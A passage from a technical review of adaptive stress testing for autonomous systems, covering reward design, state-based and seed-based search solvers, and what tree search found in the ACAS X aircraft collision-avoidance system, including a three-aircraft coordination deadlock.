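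One measure used to compare the rewards was the share of time steps in each failing run that RSS classes as unsafe. The value-based reward did only slightly better than the hand-made hint alone. The reward learned from human labels did better in both starting situations tested, and in one of them the median share rose from 21% to 32%. This is better evidence than the human labels also collected on the results, because the reward is designed to produce runs that score well on those labels, while RSS was not used to train the network.

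The method finds failures with a long dangerous build-up. The solver receives a reward at every step it spends in a state judged dangerous, so delaying the crash can raise the score as long as the run still ends in one. An engineer can learn a good deal about a driving policy from such runs, but their likelihood remains unknown because no part of the reward measures how often real drivers would behave that way.

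## Searching with the simulator's state visible, and why that is hard to build

A reward scores each step of a run, but the solver also needs information for choosing its next disturbance, and the simulator's state is the obvious source. Lee and colleagues formulate AST once for simulators that expose their full state and once for simulators that hide some or all of it. The first version is simpler in theory because standard reinforcement learning algorithms work unchanged, but few real simulators support it.

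### One step of the search

With full access, the system under test and the environment each depend only on their own current state and current inputs:

$$(\mu_{t+1}, a_t) = \text{System}(\mu_t, o_t), \qquad (z_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = \text{Environment}(z_t, a_t, x_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation the system receives and $a_t$ the action it takes. At the crosswalk, one step goes like this:

1. The solver reads $s_t$, which holds the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian and the tracking filter's current estimate.
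2. It picks $x_t$, the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors.
3. The simulator advances the pedestrian, the filter and the car by one step.
4. The simulator returns $s_{t+1}$, and the solver receives the reward for the step.

Lee and colleagues call a simulator of this kind *stateless*. It stores no state between calls, so the caller passes in a state and gets a new one back. The solver can try a second disturbance from the same moment by calling the function again with the old $s_t$. Most simulators are *stateful*, meaning they hold their state in memory and overwrite it at every step.

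Even fully visible positions and speeds may not be enough to estimate a state's expected value. Koren and Kochenderfer point out that similar states can have different expected values because the run reached them at different times. If a pedestrian is two metres from the car's path, the search has a good chance of finding a collision with 30 steps left, but a poor chance with only one. A reward can also depend on information missing from the current state. NASA's *AdaStress* documentation labels one of its optional hints, the smallest distance over the whole run, as non-Markovian. The current positions don't show how close the run came earlier. An engineer can fix both problems by adding the time and the closest approach so far to the state.

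### The 2018 neural solver

Koren and colleagues built the first solver to use state in this way, a neural network for the crosswalk. The network is feed-forward, so its output depends only on the current input. It takes each pedestrian's relative position and velocity and returns the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the solver draws that pedestrian's six disturbance values. Training also adjusts the variances, but they don't depend on the input, so the policy explores as widely at the start of a run as just before impact.

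Training alternates between running the simulator and changing the network. After each batch of runs, the algorithm estimates the *advantage* of each disturbance,

$$A(s,x) = Q(s,x) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the current policy can expect from state $s$, and $Q(s,x)$ is the total if it first applies disturbance $x$. A positive advantage means the disturbance did better than the policy's average choice. *Trust region policy optimisation* then changes the weights $\theta$ to favour such disturbances, within a limit:

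$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(x \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x \mid s)}\,A(s,x)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. Limiting it helps keep a single unrepresentative batch from changing the policy too much. Koren and colleagues used a batch size of 4,000 and found that smaller batches made the results too variable.

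They compared this solver with the seed-based tree search by the reward of the final collision path and the number of calls to the simulator's step function. The rewards below are sums of $-\log(1+M)$, so a value closer to zero means a more likely path, subject to the distortions of that shortcut.

| Scenario | Tree search, calls | Tree search, reward | Tree search, reward with sensor noise set to zero | Neural solver, calls | Neural solver, reward |
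|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from mid-lane | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from mid-lane | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

The neural solver found the higher-scoring path every time. The middle row is the most informative because the right answer is known. A pedestrian who simply keeps walking gets hit, so the most likely failure scores zero, and the neural solver came within two points of that.

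Much of the tree search's deficit comes from sensor noise. Each seed draws all six values at random from the disturbance model. A random draw lies about 2.4 standard deviations from the average and lowers the score by about 1.2 points, so 30 steps of ordinary noise and movement lose roughly 36 points before any optimisation. With the noise set to zero, the gap in the first scenario shrinks from 69 points to 9. A path with no noise has the highest density, but real sensors are always a little noisy, so no real run would look like it. Despite the gap, the two collisions in that scenario are similar. In both, the pedestrian walks into the road and turns toward the car, though in the tree search's version the pedestrian nearly stops first and then veers hard.

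In the two-pedestrian scenario, one seed fixes the disturbances for both people, so the tree search can't keep a good draw for one and change the other's. In the collision it returned, the pedestrian who isn't hit accelerates hard toward the far side of the road, which lowers the likelihood of the path.

The reported call counts make the neural solver look more efficient than it was. Koren and colleagues write that it needed less than 1% of the tree search's calls, but in the second scenario it needed 43%. They also multiplied the tree search's average count by 100, to represent the number of calls needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million calls to reach a collision in the three scenarios, so the neural solver needed about a sixth as many calls in the first, 43 times as many in the second and a sixteenth as many in the third. This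 comparison is still uneven, because the tree search's calls are counted until it reaches a collision and the neural solver's until its training has converged.

The experiment also doesn't show that reading the state helped, because the two solvers differ in their learning algorithm and in how they set disturbances too. Koren and Kochenderfer's 2019 comparison, from 32 starting conditions, is closer to a controlled test. The state-reading network found a collision from 29 of them and the tree search from 21. But the tree search's collisions had the better average reward, −193 against −230, perhaps because it found only the easier ones. A recurrent network, which has a memory and received no state, found collisions from 30. In this small scene, at least, the neural solver's success doesn't seem to depend on reading the state.

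### What a readable state makes possible

The stronger reason to give a solver access to state is that, in larger problems, a policy that maps states to disturbances can reuse its experience. If two different histories bring the pedestrian to the same spot and everything else is equal, the policy treats them as the same situation. A tree search over seeds has to explore them separately, as two unrelated branches.

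NASA has used such a policy on ACAS sXu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for small drones. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), a solver set the aircraft's turn rate, vertical rate and forward acceleration. A failure meant coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. The trained policy produced a failure in 97% of runs. This figure measures how reliably the policy causes failures, not how often drones would come that close in operation. The tested system was a compiled binary, so a policy based on simulator state can work even when the tested software is closed.

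A policy of this kind can also help estimate how often failures happen. Lipkis and Agogino draw each disturbance from a mixture: with probability $\epsilon$ from the ordinary disturbance model, and otherwise from the same model shifted to centre on the disturbance the policy recommends in the current state. This makes failures common in the samples, so they correct the bias by weighting each failure by its probability under the ordinary model divided by its probability under the mixture. A failure that the sampling made a thousand times more likely therefore counts for a thousandth. In a toy runway problem with a known failure probability of $4.0 \times 10^{-13}$, 25,000 training steps or runs (the slides give only the number) and 10 million samples gave an estimate of $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$. Plain random simulation would produce, on average,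 one failure in about 2.5 trillion runs. The runway problem is simple enough to solve by formula, though, so the result is only weak evidence of how the estimator would behave on a collision avoidance system.

A solver that can save a state and restart from it can branch from the middle of a run. Otherwise, it has to replay the run from the start to reach the branch point. In a tree of 50-step runs with nodes spread evenly over the steps, adding one step would take about 25 steps of replay on average.

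Restarting matters most for path planning, a family of methods from robotics. These treat the disturbances as a steering wheel and look for a route through the state space to a failure. The best known is the *rapidly exploring random tree*. As Corso and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts a tree at the initial state and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random target state.
2. Find the state in the tree that is nearest to the target.
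3. Look for a disturbance that moves the simulator from there toward the target. With a black-box system this means trying several and keeping the best.
4. Simulate that disturbance for one step and add the result to the tree.

A target might be a pedestrian one metre ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. Most targets are never reached, but aiming for them extends the tree into parts of the state space that random runs seldom enter. The basic algorithm ignores likelihood, so it suits falsification better than finding the most likely failure. A variant called RRT* picks the nearby state with the lowest score instead of the nearest state, and that score can in principle include how unlikely the path is.

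Some planners need to start the simulator in states that no run has produced. The survey describes a method by Koschi and colleagues (2019) that starts from a failure and grows the tree backward in time. After each extension, it simulates the whole branch again to check that it still ends in a failure. They found rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system more effectively this way. Multiple shooting, another such method, simulates many short segments from scattered starting states, looks for a chain of segments that leads to a failure, and then tries to close the gaps between them.

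A tester who can see the simulator's state can also measure how much of the state space the runs have visited, and could use that measurement to decide when to stop.

### What it costs to expose the state

Showing the solver the simulator's full state requires difficult software engineering, but no new theory. A large simulator doesn't store its state in one place. Lee and colleagues note that such programs are usually modular and that each component keeps its own variables. Even the crosswalk simulator has separate modules for the driving rules, the sensors and the tracker. To give the solver a complete $s$, someone has to write code that collects the variables from every component, which breaks the modularity. A new tracker with different variables also changes the solver's input, so the old policy no longer fits.

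Some state variables are also easy to overlook. A filter keeps its last estimate, a controller may keep a timer, and a pilot model stores an instruction that it hasn't yet carried out. If the solver's input omits one of these, two situations with identical inputs can develop differently, and the policy learns an average over the hidden cases. This produces no error message, so an engineer may never notice.

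Testers can't expose the internal state of a closed binary such as the ACAS X prototype, however much work they put in, and the same can be true of a simulator bought from a third party. Koren and Kochenderfer give this as a reason for no longer relying on state in their 2019 solver. They also cite the size of high-fidelity simulators, which may make exposing the state laborious even for a cooperative supplier.

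Restoring a state is harder than reading one because all the components have to return to the same moment, including their clocks, any messages in transit and the random number generators. A planner that invents a starting state must also set the tracker's memory to match the scene. If it places a pedestrian at the kerb but the tracker has them stored as five metres away, the car may hit them because of an error that no sequence of disturbances could have produced. Many reinforcement learning algorithms don't need to restore arbitrary states, since they only reset the simulator and step it forward.

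Path planning also needs a distance between states. Lee and colleagues object that it's unclear what distance to use once a state has many variables of mixed types and scales. How many metres of pedestrian position equal 1 m/s of car speed, or an alert that is on instead of off? Ordinary straight-line distance has another defect, which Corso and colleagues explain: it ignores whether the system can get from one state to the other. A spot one metre behind a moving car is near by that measure, but the car won't return to it. One remedy in their survey, from Kim and colleagues (2005), is to estimate the travel time instead:

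$$t(s, s_{\text{goal}}) = \begin{cases} d(s, s_{\text{goal}})/v & \text{if } v > 0 \\ \infty & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the fastest rate at which any disturbance can close the distance $d$. Computing $v$ exactly takes white-box knowledge of the system. Without it, the tester has to estimate $v$ from simulations or expertise, and still has to choose $d$.

The last item on Koren and Kochenderfer's list is retraining. They trained the 2018 solver from one starting condition at a time, and the crosswalk has five starting variables: the pedestrian's two position coordinates, the car's position, and the speed of each. Splitting each variable's range into $b$ parts requires $b^5$ training runs, which is 32 for two parts, 243 for three and 100,000 for ten. At 0.8 million calls each, 243 runs would take about 194 million calls, even though three values per variable is very coarse.

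Reading the state doesn't cause this last drawback, because a network that takes the state as input could also train on runs from random starting points. Koren and Kochenderfer removed the state input and introduced random starts in the same paper, which makes the two changes easy to confuse.

### The two interfaces of AdaStress

NASA's AdaStress software separates some of these demands. The solver steers a black-box simulation by setting its seed, and the simulation returns the log-probability of the disturbances it drew. A grey-box simulation gives the solver a list of its random variables and their distributions, such as wind with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the solver passes back a value for each variable.

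Neither interface requires access to the state, because `observe`, the function that returns an observation of the simulation, is optional in both. An engineer can therefore expose disturbances such as the wind without exposing the aircraft's state, or the reverse.

Whether the simulator's state is visible determines which solvers make sense. AdaStress calls tree search and plain random search *local* solvers because they return particular failing sequences, normally from a fixed start. Its *global* solvers return a policy that maps observations to disturbances and can produce failures from other starting points. One of these, Q-learning, uses a table to store a value for every combination of state and disturbance. With the default ten divisions per variable, the crosswalk's four inputs and six disturbances would need a table of $10^{10}$ entries. The other, soft actor-critic, replaces the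 table with neural networks.

An older package, *POMDPStressTesting.jl* (Moss, 2021), uses the same terms with different meanings. Its user writes seven functions. Two are for a grey-box simulator and cover its random variables and how they change. The other five are for the black-box system; they start it, run it, and report the distance to failure, whether a failure has occurred, and whether the run is over. No function returns the state. NASA's documentation credits this package for the terms, but warns that the two packages use them differently and that code for one won't run in the other without changes.

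AdaStress can also run the simulation and the solver as separate processes that exchange minimal information, encrypted if needed. NASA lists withholding information from the tester as one use of this setup. For example, a supplier could let an outside party stress test its product without handing over the product or its state.

### Coupled simulations

Ship simulations make the access problem worse, because they join closed models from several suppliers. In a *co-simulation* like this, each model runs on its own and exchanges values with the others at set times. Sadjina, Kyllingstad and Skjong (2025), in *Decreasing Risk in the Design of Large Coupled Systems*, argue that the simulation is only partly a black box even when every model in it is closed, because the tester can still see which outputs feed which inputs and read every signal that passes between the models. Some suppliers may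 also expose derivatives or, more rarely, internal states.

Sadjina and colleagues write that the standard versions of AST need either full access to the state, which most industrial co-simulations rule out, or full control over every random number in the system and its environment, which is "at least challenging to implement in practice". Saving and restoring a run is often impossible too. The Functional Mock-up Interface, a common format for packaging such models, specifies how to store and restore a model's state and how to read derivatives, but each model's developers decide whether to support these functions.

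They propose a research plan, and they had found little or no earlier work that combined stress testing with co-simulation. The plan's weak point is that the visible signals may not determine the hidden state. Two power systems can deliver the same voltage now while one is about to shut down. In their own example, an uncrewed battery-electric ferry, they expect that a good measure of how close the ferry came to failure could depend on hidden information, such as its control system's estimate of its surroundings. Coupling the programs also introduces numerical errors that a single simulator wouldn't have, so an engineer must check that a failure isn't an artefact of the coupling.

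Sitorus and colleagues studied the combination a year later in their ship study. Their solver works from the signals it can observe and uses a recurrent network to compensate for missing information. Because each component has a standard interface, they could also swap in another version of the collision avoidance system and apply the trained solver to it. They report that the solver can still be effective.

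### Access to the inside of the tested system

All the access so far has been to the simulator. A tester with the source code or weights of the tested system has another option, which is to compute how a small change in each disturbance would change the outcome. For a run that ends at step $T$ with miss distance $d$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial d}{\partial s_T}\,\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial s_{t+2}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial x_t}.$$

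A path of 50 steps with six disturbances each has 300 such derivatives. A tester who can only run the simulator needs 301 runs to approximate them, one for the original path and one for each small change. A *differentiable simulator*, built so that software can apply the chain rule through every step, computes all 300 from one run and one backward pass.

Every factor in the product depends on both the tested system and its environment, so computing it requires access to both. The weights of a driving network are no use for this purpose if the physics engine around it is closed. This is one reason gradients are rarely used in AST. Corso and colleagues exclude gradient methods from their survey's black-box setting, and Sadjina and colleagues think they could be used only where the variables and the objective both belong to parts that expose derivatives.

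Gradients also mislead where the system's behaviour changes abruptly. The car ignores people on the pavement, so moving the crosswalk pedestrian a centimetre closer while they are still there does not change its response, and the gradient gives no information about the rule that makes the car vulnerable. Even in smooth problems, following a gradient can end at a local optimum.

A tester without internal access can build a substitute. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an imitation attack in which the attacker trains a second network to copy the target's behaviour, uses white-box methods to find a disturbance that harms the copy, and applies it to the target. This method would suit AST because the real simulator can check every candidate. A poor copy would waste simulation time and could miss failures, but it couldn't add false failures to the results.

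Access to the tested network's activations is useful even without gradients. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that observe, at every step, the state of the world and the internal state of the agent they attack. In tests on two-player games and text-generating language models, these white-box adversaries could outperform black-box controls early in training and after performance had levelled off. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey of such attacks, the adversary's input can include the target's chosen action, its estimate of how well it is doing, and the raw scores from which it picks its action.

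This is direct evidence that a learned policy's internals help an adversary to defeat it. It doesn't establish the same for AST, because these adversaries train to lower the target's reward and aren't penalised for unlikely behaviour. The missing penalty could make a large difference. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) reports that, in simulated contests between robots, adversaries win by moving their bodies in ways that drive the victim's activations far from their normal range. An AST solver could use abnormal activations to guide its search before it has found its first failure. But activations may be abnormal because the situation is very rare, and the disturbance model penalises such situations.

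## Searching with only the random seed, and what it found in aircraft collision avoidance

The ACAS X prototype was a sealed binary with hidden memory, so testers had almost none of the access described so far. Lee and colleagues therefore built a search that controls only the simulator's source of randomness.

Simulators generate random events with a *pseudorandom number generator*, an algorithm that turns a seed into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series, so a solver that sets the seed before each step fixes every random event in that step, though it can't predict what those events will be. If the result is useful, the solver can reproduce the same events by sending the same seed again.

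### The seed-action simulator

Lee and colleagues call a program that works this way a *seed-action simulator*. It offers the solver three calls:

- `Initialize` returns the simulator to one fixed starting state.
- `Step` takes a seed and advances the simulation by one step.
- `IsTerminal` reports whether the run has ended, either in a failure or because time has run out.

When `Step` is called, the simulator loads the seed $\bar{x}$ into its generator and draws a disturbance $x$ from the disturbance model. It then computes the likelihood $\rho = p(x \mid s)$ of that disturbance, a flag $e$ for whether the current state is a failure, and the miss distance $d$. Finally, it overwrites the current state with the next one and returns $(\rho, e, d)$ to the solver, which never receives the state or the disturbance.

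$e$ and $d$ describe the state before the move, so the solver has to call `Step` once more after a run ends to get the outcome. A run with 50 disturbances therefore takes 51 calls.

The 2015 version of the interface returned only the likelihood and the flag, and every run without a failure scored minus infinity. Lee and colleagues found that this made the search largely random until it reached a failure, so they added the miss distance for the aircraft experiments.

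If the solver picks seeds uniformly at random, the simulator draws its disturbances from the disturbance model, as in ordinary random simulation. The solver doesn't need information about the number or type of disturbances, so an engineer can add a wind model to the simulator without changing the search. Koren and colleagues attribute the use of seeds, rather than explicit control of everything, to the complexity of the aircraft simulator, which includes models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. In the POMDPStressTesting.jl package, the user chooses between the two approaches with one setting, and SISL's *Guide* recommends seeds when the individual random values are hard to access.

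### How the tree search picks seeds

The solver is a version of *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that became widely known through computer Go. It builds a tree of the choices it has tried, keeps an average score for each, and spends more of its runs on the branches that have scored well.

In an ordinary search tree, each node stands for a state, and the algorithm must be able to put the system back into that state. With a hidden state this is impossible. Lee and colleagues replace the state by the list of seeds that led to it:

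$$\bar{s}_t = [\bar{x}_0, \bar{x}_1, \dots, \bar{x}_{t-1}].$$

To return to a node, the solver calls `Initialize` and sends the same seeds again. Each step is deterministic once its seed is fixed, so the simulator reaches the same hidden state.

Every iteration of the search is one complete run from the start, and it has four parts.

**Selection.** The solver starts at the root, the empty list, and works down through nodes it has already stored. At each one it either tries a new seed or reuses an old one. It reuses the seed with the highest value of

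$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}.$$

$Q$ is the average score of runs that used this seed at this node, counting only rewards from the node onward. $N$ is the number of visits to the node, and $n$ is the number that used the seed. The square root is large for seeds the solver has seldom tried, so the solver will try a seed again even after a poor early result. The sum is an *upper confidence bound*, an optimistic estimate of how good the seed might be, and the constant $c$ sets how optimistic it is.

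**Widening.** Standard tree search tries every option at a node before it repeats any. A 32-bit seed has over four billion values, so the search would never repeat one and the averages would mean nothing. *Progressive widening* limits the number of seeds at each node. The solver may draw a new one only while

$$\text{number of seeds at the node} \;<\; k\,N^{\alpha}.$$

The aircraft experiments used $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$. With these values, a node gets its first four seeds on visits 1, 3, 6 and 9, and has about 320 seeds after 2,000 visits.

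Rollout begins when the run reaches a list of seeds that isn't in the tree. The solver adds the list as a new node and finishes the run with random seeds.

**Backup.** The solver adds up the rewards and updates the average $Q$ for each seed it chose inside the tree. It also saves the whole run if it is the best so far, because the best run will probably include a rollout, and the tree doesn't store the seeds of rollouts.

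### A three-step example

Suppose a small aircraft drifts sideways in gusty wind for three steps. At each step, a gust moves it by a distance in metres drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A total drift of 3 metres or more is a failure, but the solver can't see the drift. A gust of $x$ metres scores $-x^2/2$, which is its log-density relative to calm air. A failure adds 10 points, and a safe run loses one point for each metre it falls short of 3.

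| Run | Seeds sent | Gusts drawn (m) | Final drift (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17, 52, 8 | 0.2, −0.5, 0.4 | 0.1 | −3.13 |
| 2 | 31, 90, 4 | 1.2, 0.3, −0.1 | 1.4 | −2.37 |
| 3 | 31, 77, 23 | 1.2, 1.1, 0.8 | 3.1 | 8.36 |
| 4 | 64, 5, 39 | −0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | −0.6 | −4.03 |

The tree is empty at the start, so run 1 creates the root and is otherwise a pure rollout. In run 2 the solver adds the first seed, 31, to the root, creates a node for it, and completes the run at random.

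In run 3 the widening rule doesn't yet allow a second seed at the root, so the solver sends 31 again. The simulator draws the same gust of 1.2 metres and reaches the same hidden state. From there the solver tries a new seed, 77, adds a node for it, and finishes with a random seed, 23. The aircraft drifts 3.1 metres, and the solver stores the list 31, 77, 23 as its best path. The average for seed 31 at the root rises to 2.99.

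In run 4, the solver visits the root for the third time since creating it, so it tries a second seed there, 64, which does badly. In run 5, it has to choose between seeds 31 and 64. With $c = 1$, their upper bounds are 3.82 and −2.85, so the solver reuses 31 and then 77, and only the third gust is new.

With $c = 100$, the value used in the aircraft experiments, the bounds would be 86 and 114, and the solver would pick seed 64 because it has tried that seed less often. The right value of $c$ depends on the scale of the scores. In the aircraft experiments the scores averaged well below −1,000, so $c = 100$ added only a modest amount of exploration.

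The example is luckier than most searches. About one random run in 24 fails in this problem, so a failure was easy to find. The result is also close to the optimum: the most likely way to fail is three gusts of exactly 1 metre, which scores 8.5.

### How far down the tree reaches

The widening rule can keep the search tree from reaching the later steps of a long run. The search has to visit each of a node's seeds at least once, so the best branch gets only part of its parent's visits, and the number shrinks further at each level. With 2,000 iterations and the aircraft settings, the tree would be about 25 levels deep even if every spare visit went to the best branch, while encounters last up to 50 steps. The remaining steps would come from random rollouts, and the near collisions in the published examples happen between 36 and 50 seconds into an encounter.

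That calculation applies to the algorithm in the 2020 journal article, which grows one tree from the start of the run. In the 2015 paper, the solver instead picks the best first seed after a fixed number of iterations, moves the root of the search one step forward and searches again, repeating this until it has chosen every seed. This procedure does optimise the late steps, but it needs a new batch of runs for each step. The two papers list the same settings and report the same results, so it isn't clear which procedure produced those results.

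The $Q$ values in the tree are also poorly suited to this task because they are averages, while the goal is to find the single best path. A branch with one excellent failure and thirty poor rollouts therefore gets a low $Q$. Storing the best path keeps it from being lost but doesn't steer later runs toward it. Moss and colleagues, in their work on flight management software, changed the rollout so that halfway through it reuses the best action found so far, which makes the search return to promising failures and improve their likelihood.

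### What the simulator must still provide

Lee and colleagues write that the method needs only the ability to set the simulator's global seed, which they call "generally easy to do in software simulators". This is true when a single random number generator is the simulator's only source of variation, but many simulators have more than one source. A sensor model from another supplier may have its own generator, a program may read the computer's clock, and parallel threads may finish in a different order each time. Sadjina and colleagues were referring to such industrial simulations when they called full control over random numbers difficult in practice.

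*NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for training software that defends computer networks, illustrates the work involved. According to the paper, one generator drives all the random actions in a run, and every component that keeps state gets a new seed at each reset. Timestamps in the simulated logs advance from a seeded starting time instead of the real clock. Automated tests compare whole runs bit for bit, and one test interleaves two simulations in the same process to check that neither affects the other. *NetForge RL* is seeded once per run, but a seed-action simulator has to accept a new seed at every step and pass it to every component that draws random numbers.

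A single uncontrolled source of randomness can make the search unreliable in a way that is easy to miss. If a radar model draws its noise from its own private generator, the seed list 31, 77 leads to a different state on each visit. The averages in the tree then mix several situations, and the failure that the search returns may not happen again when an engineer replays it. An engineer can easily check for this by replaying the returned seeds a few times and comparing the results.

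The likelihood $\rho$ also has to come from inside the environment, because a seed doesn't show whether it will produce a light breeze or a very rare gust. The environment's developers must therefore add code that multiplies the densities of all the random values drawn in a step and reports the product. The tested system needs no such change, which is why the method worked with the ACAS X binary.

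### What a seed hides

A good random number generator produces unrelated numbers from neighbouring seeds, such as 41 and 42, so finding a useful seed doesn't help a solver find a better one.

In the gust example, the first two gusts of the failing run add up to 2.3 metres, so the third must be at least 0.7 metres to cause a failure, and it was 0.8. A solver that could set the gust directly would lower it slightly to get a more likely failure, but one that controls only the seed has to try another seed, and only about 3% of seeds give a gust between 0.7 and 0.8 metres.

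This gets much worse with more variables, because one seed fixes all the disturbances in a step. The crosswalk simulation has six disturbances for each pedestrian. If a good step needs each one to fall within half a standard deviation of zero, about one seed in 320 produces such a step with one pedestrian, and about one in 100,000 with two. This explains much of the tree search's poor performance with two pedestrians.

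A neural network would gain nothing from taking seeds as its actions, because it learns by assuming that similar actions have similar results, and nearby seeds can produce unrelated results. Tree search doesn't need that assumption because it treats each seed as a separate option with its own average. This makes it suitable for seeds but also slow.

Replaying every run from the start and treating two routes to the same situation as unrelated branches slow the search further. A list of seeds also reproduces a failure only from the same starting state and in the same version of the simulator. If a developer adds a random draw anywhere, the old seeds produce different disturbances, and the stored failures are lost unless someone also recorded the disturbances.

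Seed-based tree search is still in use, sometimes for problems it doesn't suit. Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov (2026), in *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification*, use it to plan wear tests on computer chips. The tester wants one kind of wear to become measurable before two other kinds destroy the chip, so the goal is close to the opposite of a failure search. Over 5,000 simulated tests, the success rate rose from 20% in the first 500 to over 54% in the last 500, and they describe exact replay as critical to the approach. But their planner chooses from only 288 combinations of voltage, current, temperature and duration. The seeds run from 0 to $2^{32}-1$, so about 15 million seeds correspond to each combination, and the tree treats each seed as a different choice. Picking the combination directly would keep exact replay and let the averages build up much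 faster.

### Stress testing ACAS X

The arguments for using seeds were much stronger for ACAS X, which was supplied as a binary whose internal state was not accessible. One alternative was formal methods, which cover every possible state of a model, and other groups had already applied them to ACAS X. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains that the full system was too large for those studies, so they concentrated on core components and generally used simpler models of pilots and aircraft.

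Collision avoidance systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. These instructions are called *resolution advisories*. A first advisory might be to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and a stronger one to climb at 2,500. The system can also reverse an advisory if the situation changes. When it issues an advisory, it sends a message to other equipped aircraft nearby so that two aircraft don't both climb.

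Lee and colleagues' simulator ran at one step per second, with the same ACAS X prototype on every aircraft. Sensors had no noise. Simulated pilots always obeyed, five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one. The only disturbances were the changes in speed, turn rate and vertical speed that the pilots would have commanded anyway. During an advisory, the pilot's vertical command followed it, but the search could still influence turns and speed.

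One set of searches covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations each, and another covered 100 encounters among three aircraft, with 1,000 iterations each. The starting positions for two aircraft came from the model fitted to US radar data. The three aircraft started evenly spaced on a circle and headed for its centre, so they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened.

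The search reached a near mid-air collision from 18 of the starting positions with two aircraft and 25 of those with three. Neither figure measures how often the system fails in flight, because the search started with aircraft already on course for a dangerous encounter. The two figures also can't be compared with each other, because the starting positions and the number of iterations differ.

### Against random simulation

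To see whether the tree helped, Lee and colleagues gave the tree search and plain random simulation the same computing time on a laptop, up to about 2,500 seconds, and repeated this for 100 two-aircraft encounters. The tree search found more near collisions the longer it ran, while random simulation found none at any time limit. Comparing them by time is fairer than comparing them by number of runs, because the tree search does extra work between runs.

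The result is convincing evidence about how to find a near collision from a given starting position, but weaker evidence about random simulation in general. The journal article also lists figures from a study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, in which a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of $1.744 \times 10^{-4}$ over 5,956,128 simulated encounters. If that probability is simply the fraction of encounters that ended in a near collision, random simulation found about 1,000 of them. Each of those runs had a new starting position, and safety studies of this kind normally include sensor noise and altimeter errors, which the stress tests left out. Random simulation can therefore also find near collisions if there are enough runs, but it isn't designed to find the most likely one, and it may take a very long time to find any in a particular encounter.

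Random simulation is also a weak baseline. In their later flight management study, Moss and colleagues added a stronger one, the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits the sampling distribution to the most promising runs. Their tree search found more failures than either baseline, and the failures were more severe and relatively more likely.

### What the near collisions looked like

Lee and colleagues sorted the two-aircraft cases by hand. Several involved the five-second delay. In one, the system tells the higher aircraft to climb, which is sensible at that moment. Before the pilot responds, the two aircraft cross in altitude. The pilot then begins to climb from below, toward the other aircraft. The system reverses its advisory, but the pilot needs another three seconds to react, and the near collision occurs at 36 seconds.

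In other cases, two aircraft fly level at different altitudes and one suddenly accelerates toward the other just as they are about to pass, leaving too little time for any advisory to help. Lee and colleagues add that these cases are even rarer in reality than in their model, because real pilots receive a traffic alert well before the first advisory and the simulator doesn't include its effect. A designer could make the system intervene earlier, but that would produce more alerts in ordinary flight.

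Most of the near collisions had several causes at once. In the 36-second case, the two aircraft also had to turn toward each other, and one had to change its vertical speed twice before the advisory. A test engineer writing scenarios by hand would probably not think of that combination, which is a good argument for an automated search. Having several causes also makes the results hard to act on, because no single change to the software would remove these near collisions.

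The most useful finding came from encounters between three aircraft. Coordination messages pass between pairs, and each message in effect settles which of the two will climb and which will descend. One of three aircraft may receive contradictory messages from the other two, in which case it stays level while they climb and descend around it. The search found encounters in which all three received contradictory messages. They all got the same multi-aircraft advisory with the same vertical rate and complied, so they converged without gaining vertical separation and had a near collision at 38 seconds. The 2015 paper calls this a coordination deadlock.

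When Lee and colleagues took this to the ACAS X developers, they learned that it was a known issue with coordinating several aircraft in pairs, and that developers of both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it. The search had found this known fault without any hint, from a binary that nobody on the testing side could read. This is better evidence for the method than the crosswalk example, where the weakness was there by design.

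The deadlock was also by far the most likely of the published near collisions from these two sets of encounters, with a probability density of $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$. Another three-aircraft case, in which one aircraft has no room to manoeuvre between the other two, had a density of $1.0 \times 10^{-16}$. The two runs differ in length by only one second, so run length distorts this comparison less than most. The deadlock happens without erratic flying, because the pilots follow the system's instructions and the logic itself causes the conflict.

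### Comparing two systems with the same seeds

Some near collisions cannot be prevented by any collision avoidance system. ACAS X was about to replace TCAS, so the more pressing question for the aviation authority was whether the new system would fail in encounters that TCAS handles.

Lee and colleagues compare the system under test with a baseline using *differential adaptive stress testing*, which runs two copies of the simulator side by side, one for each system. Both copies receive the same seed at every step. The solver treats the pair as one larger seed-action simulator, so the tree search needs no changes. A tester could instead collect failures of one system and replay them with the other, but Lee and colleagues point out that this wastes effort because the search for failures doesn't account for how the other system behaves.

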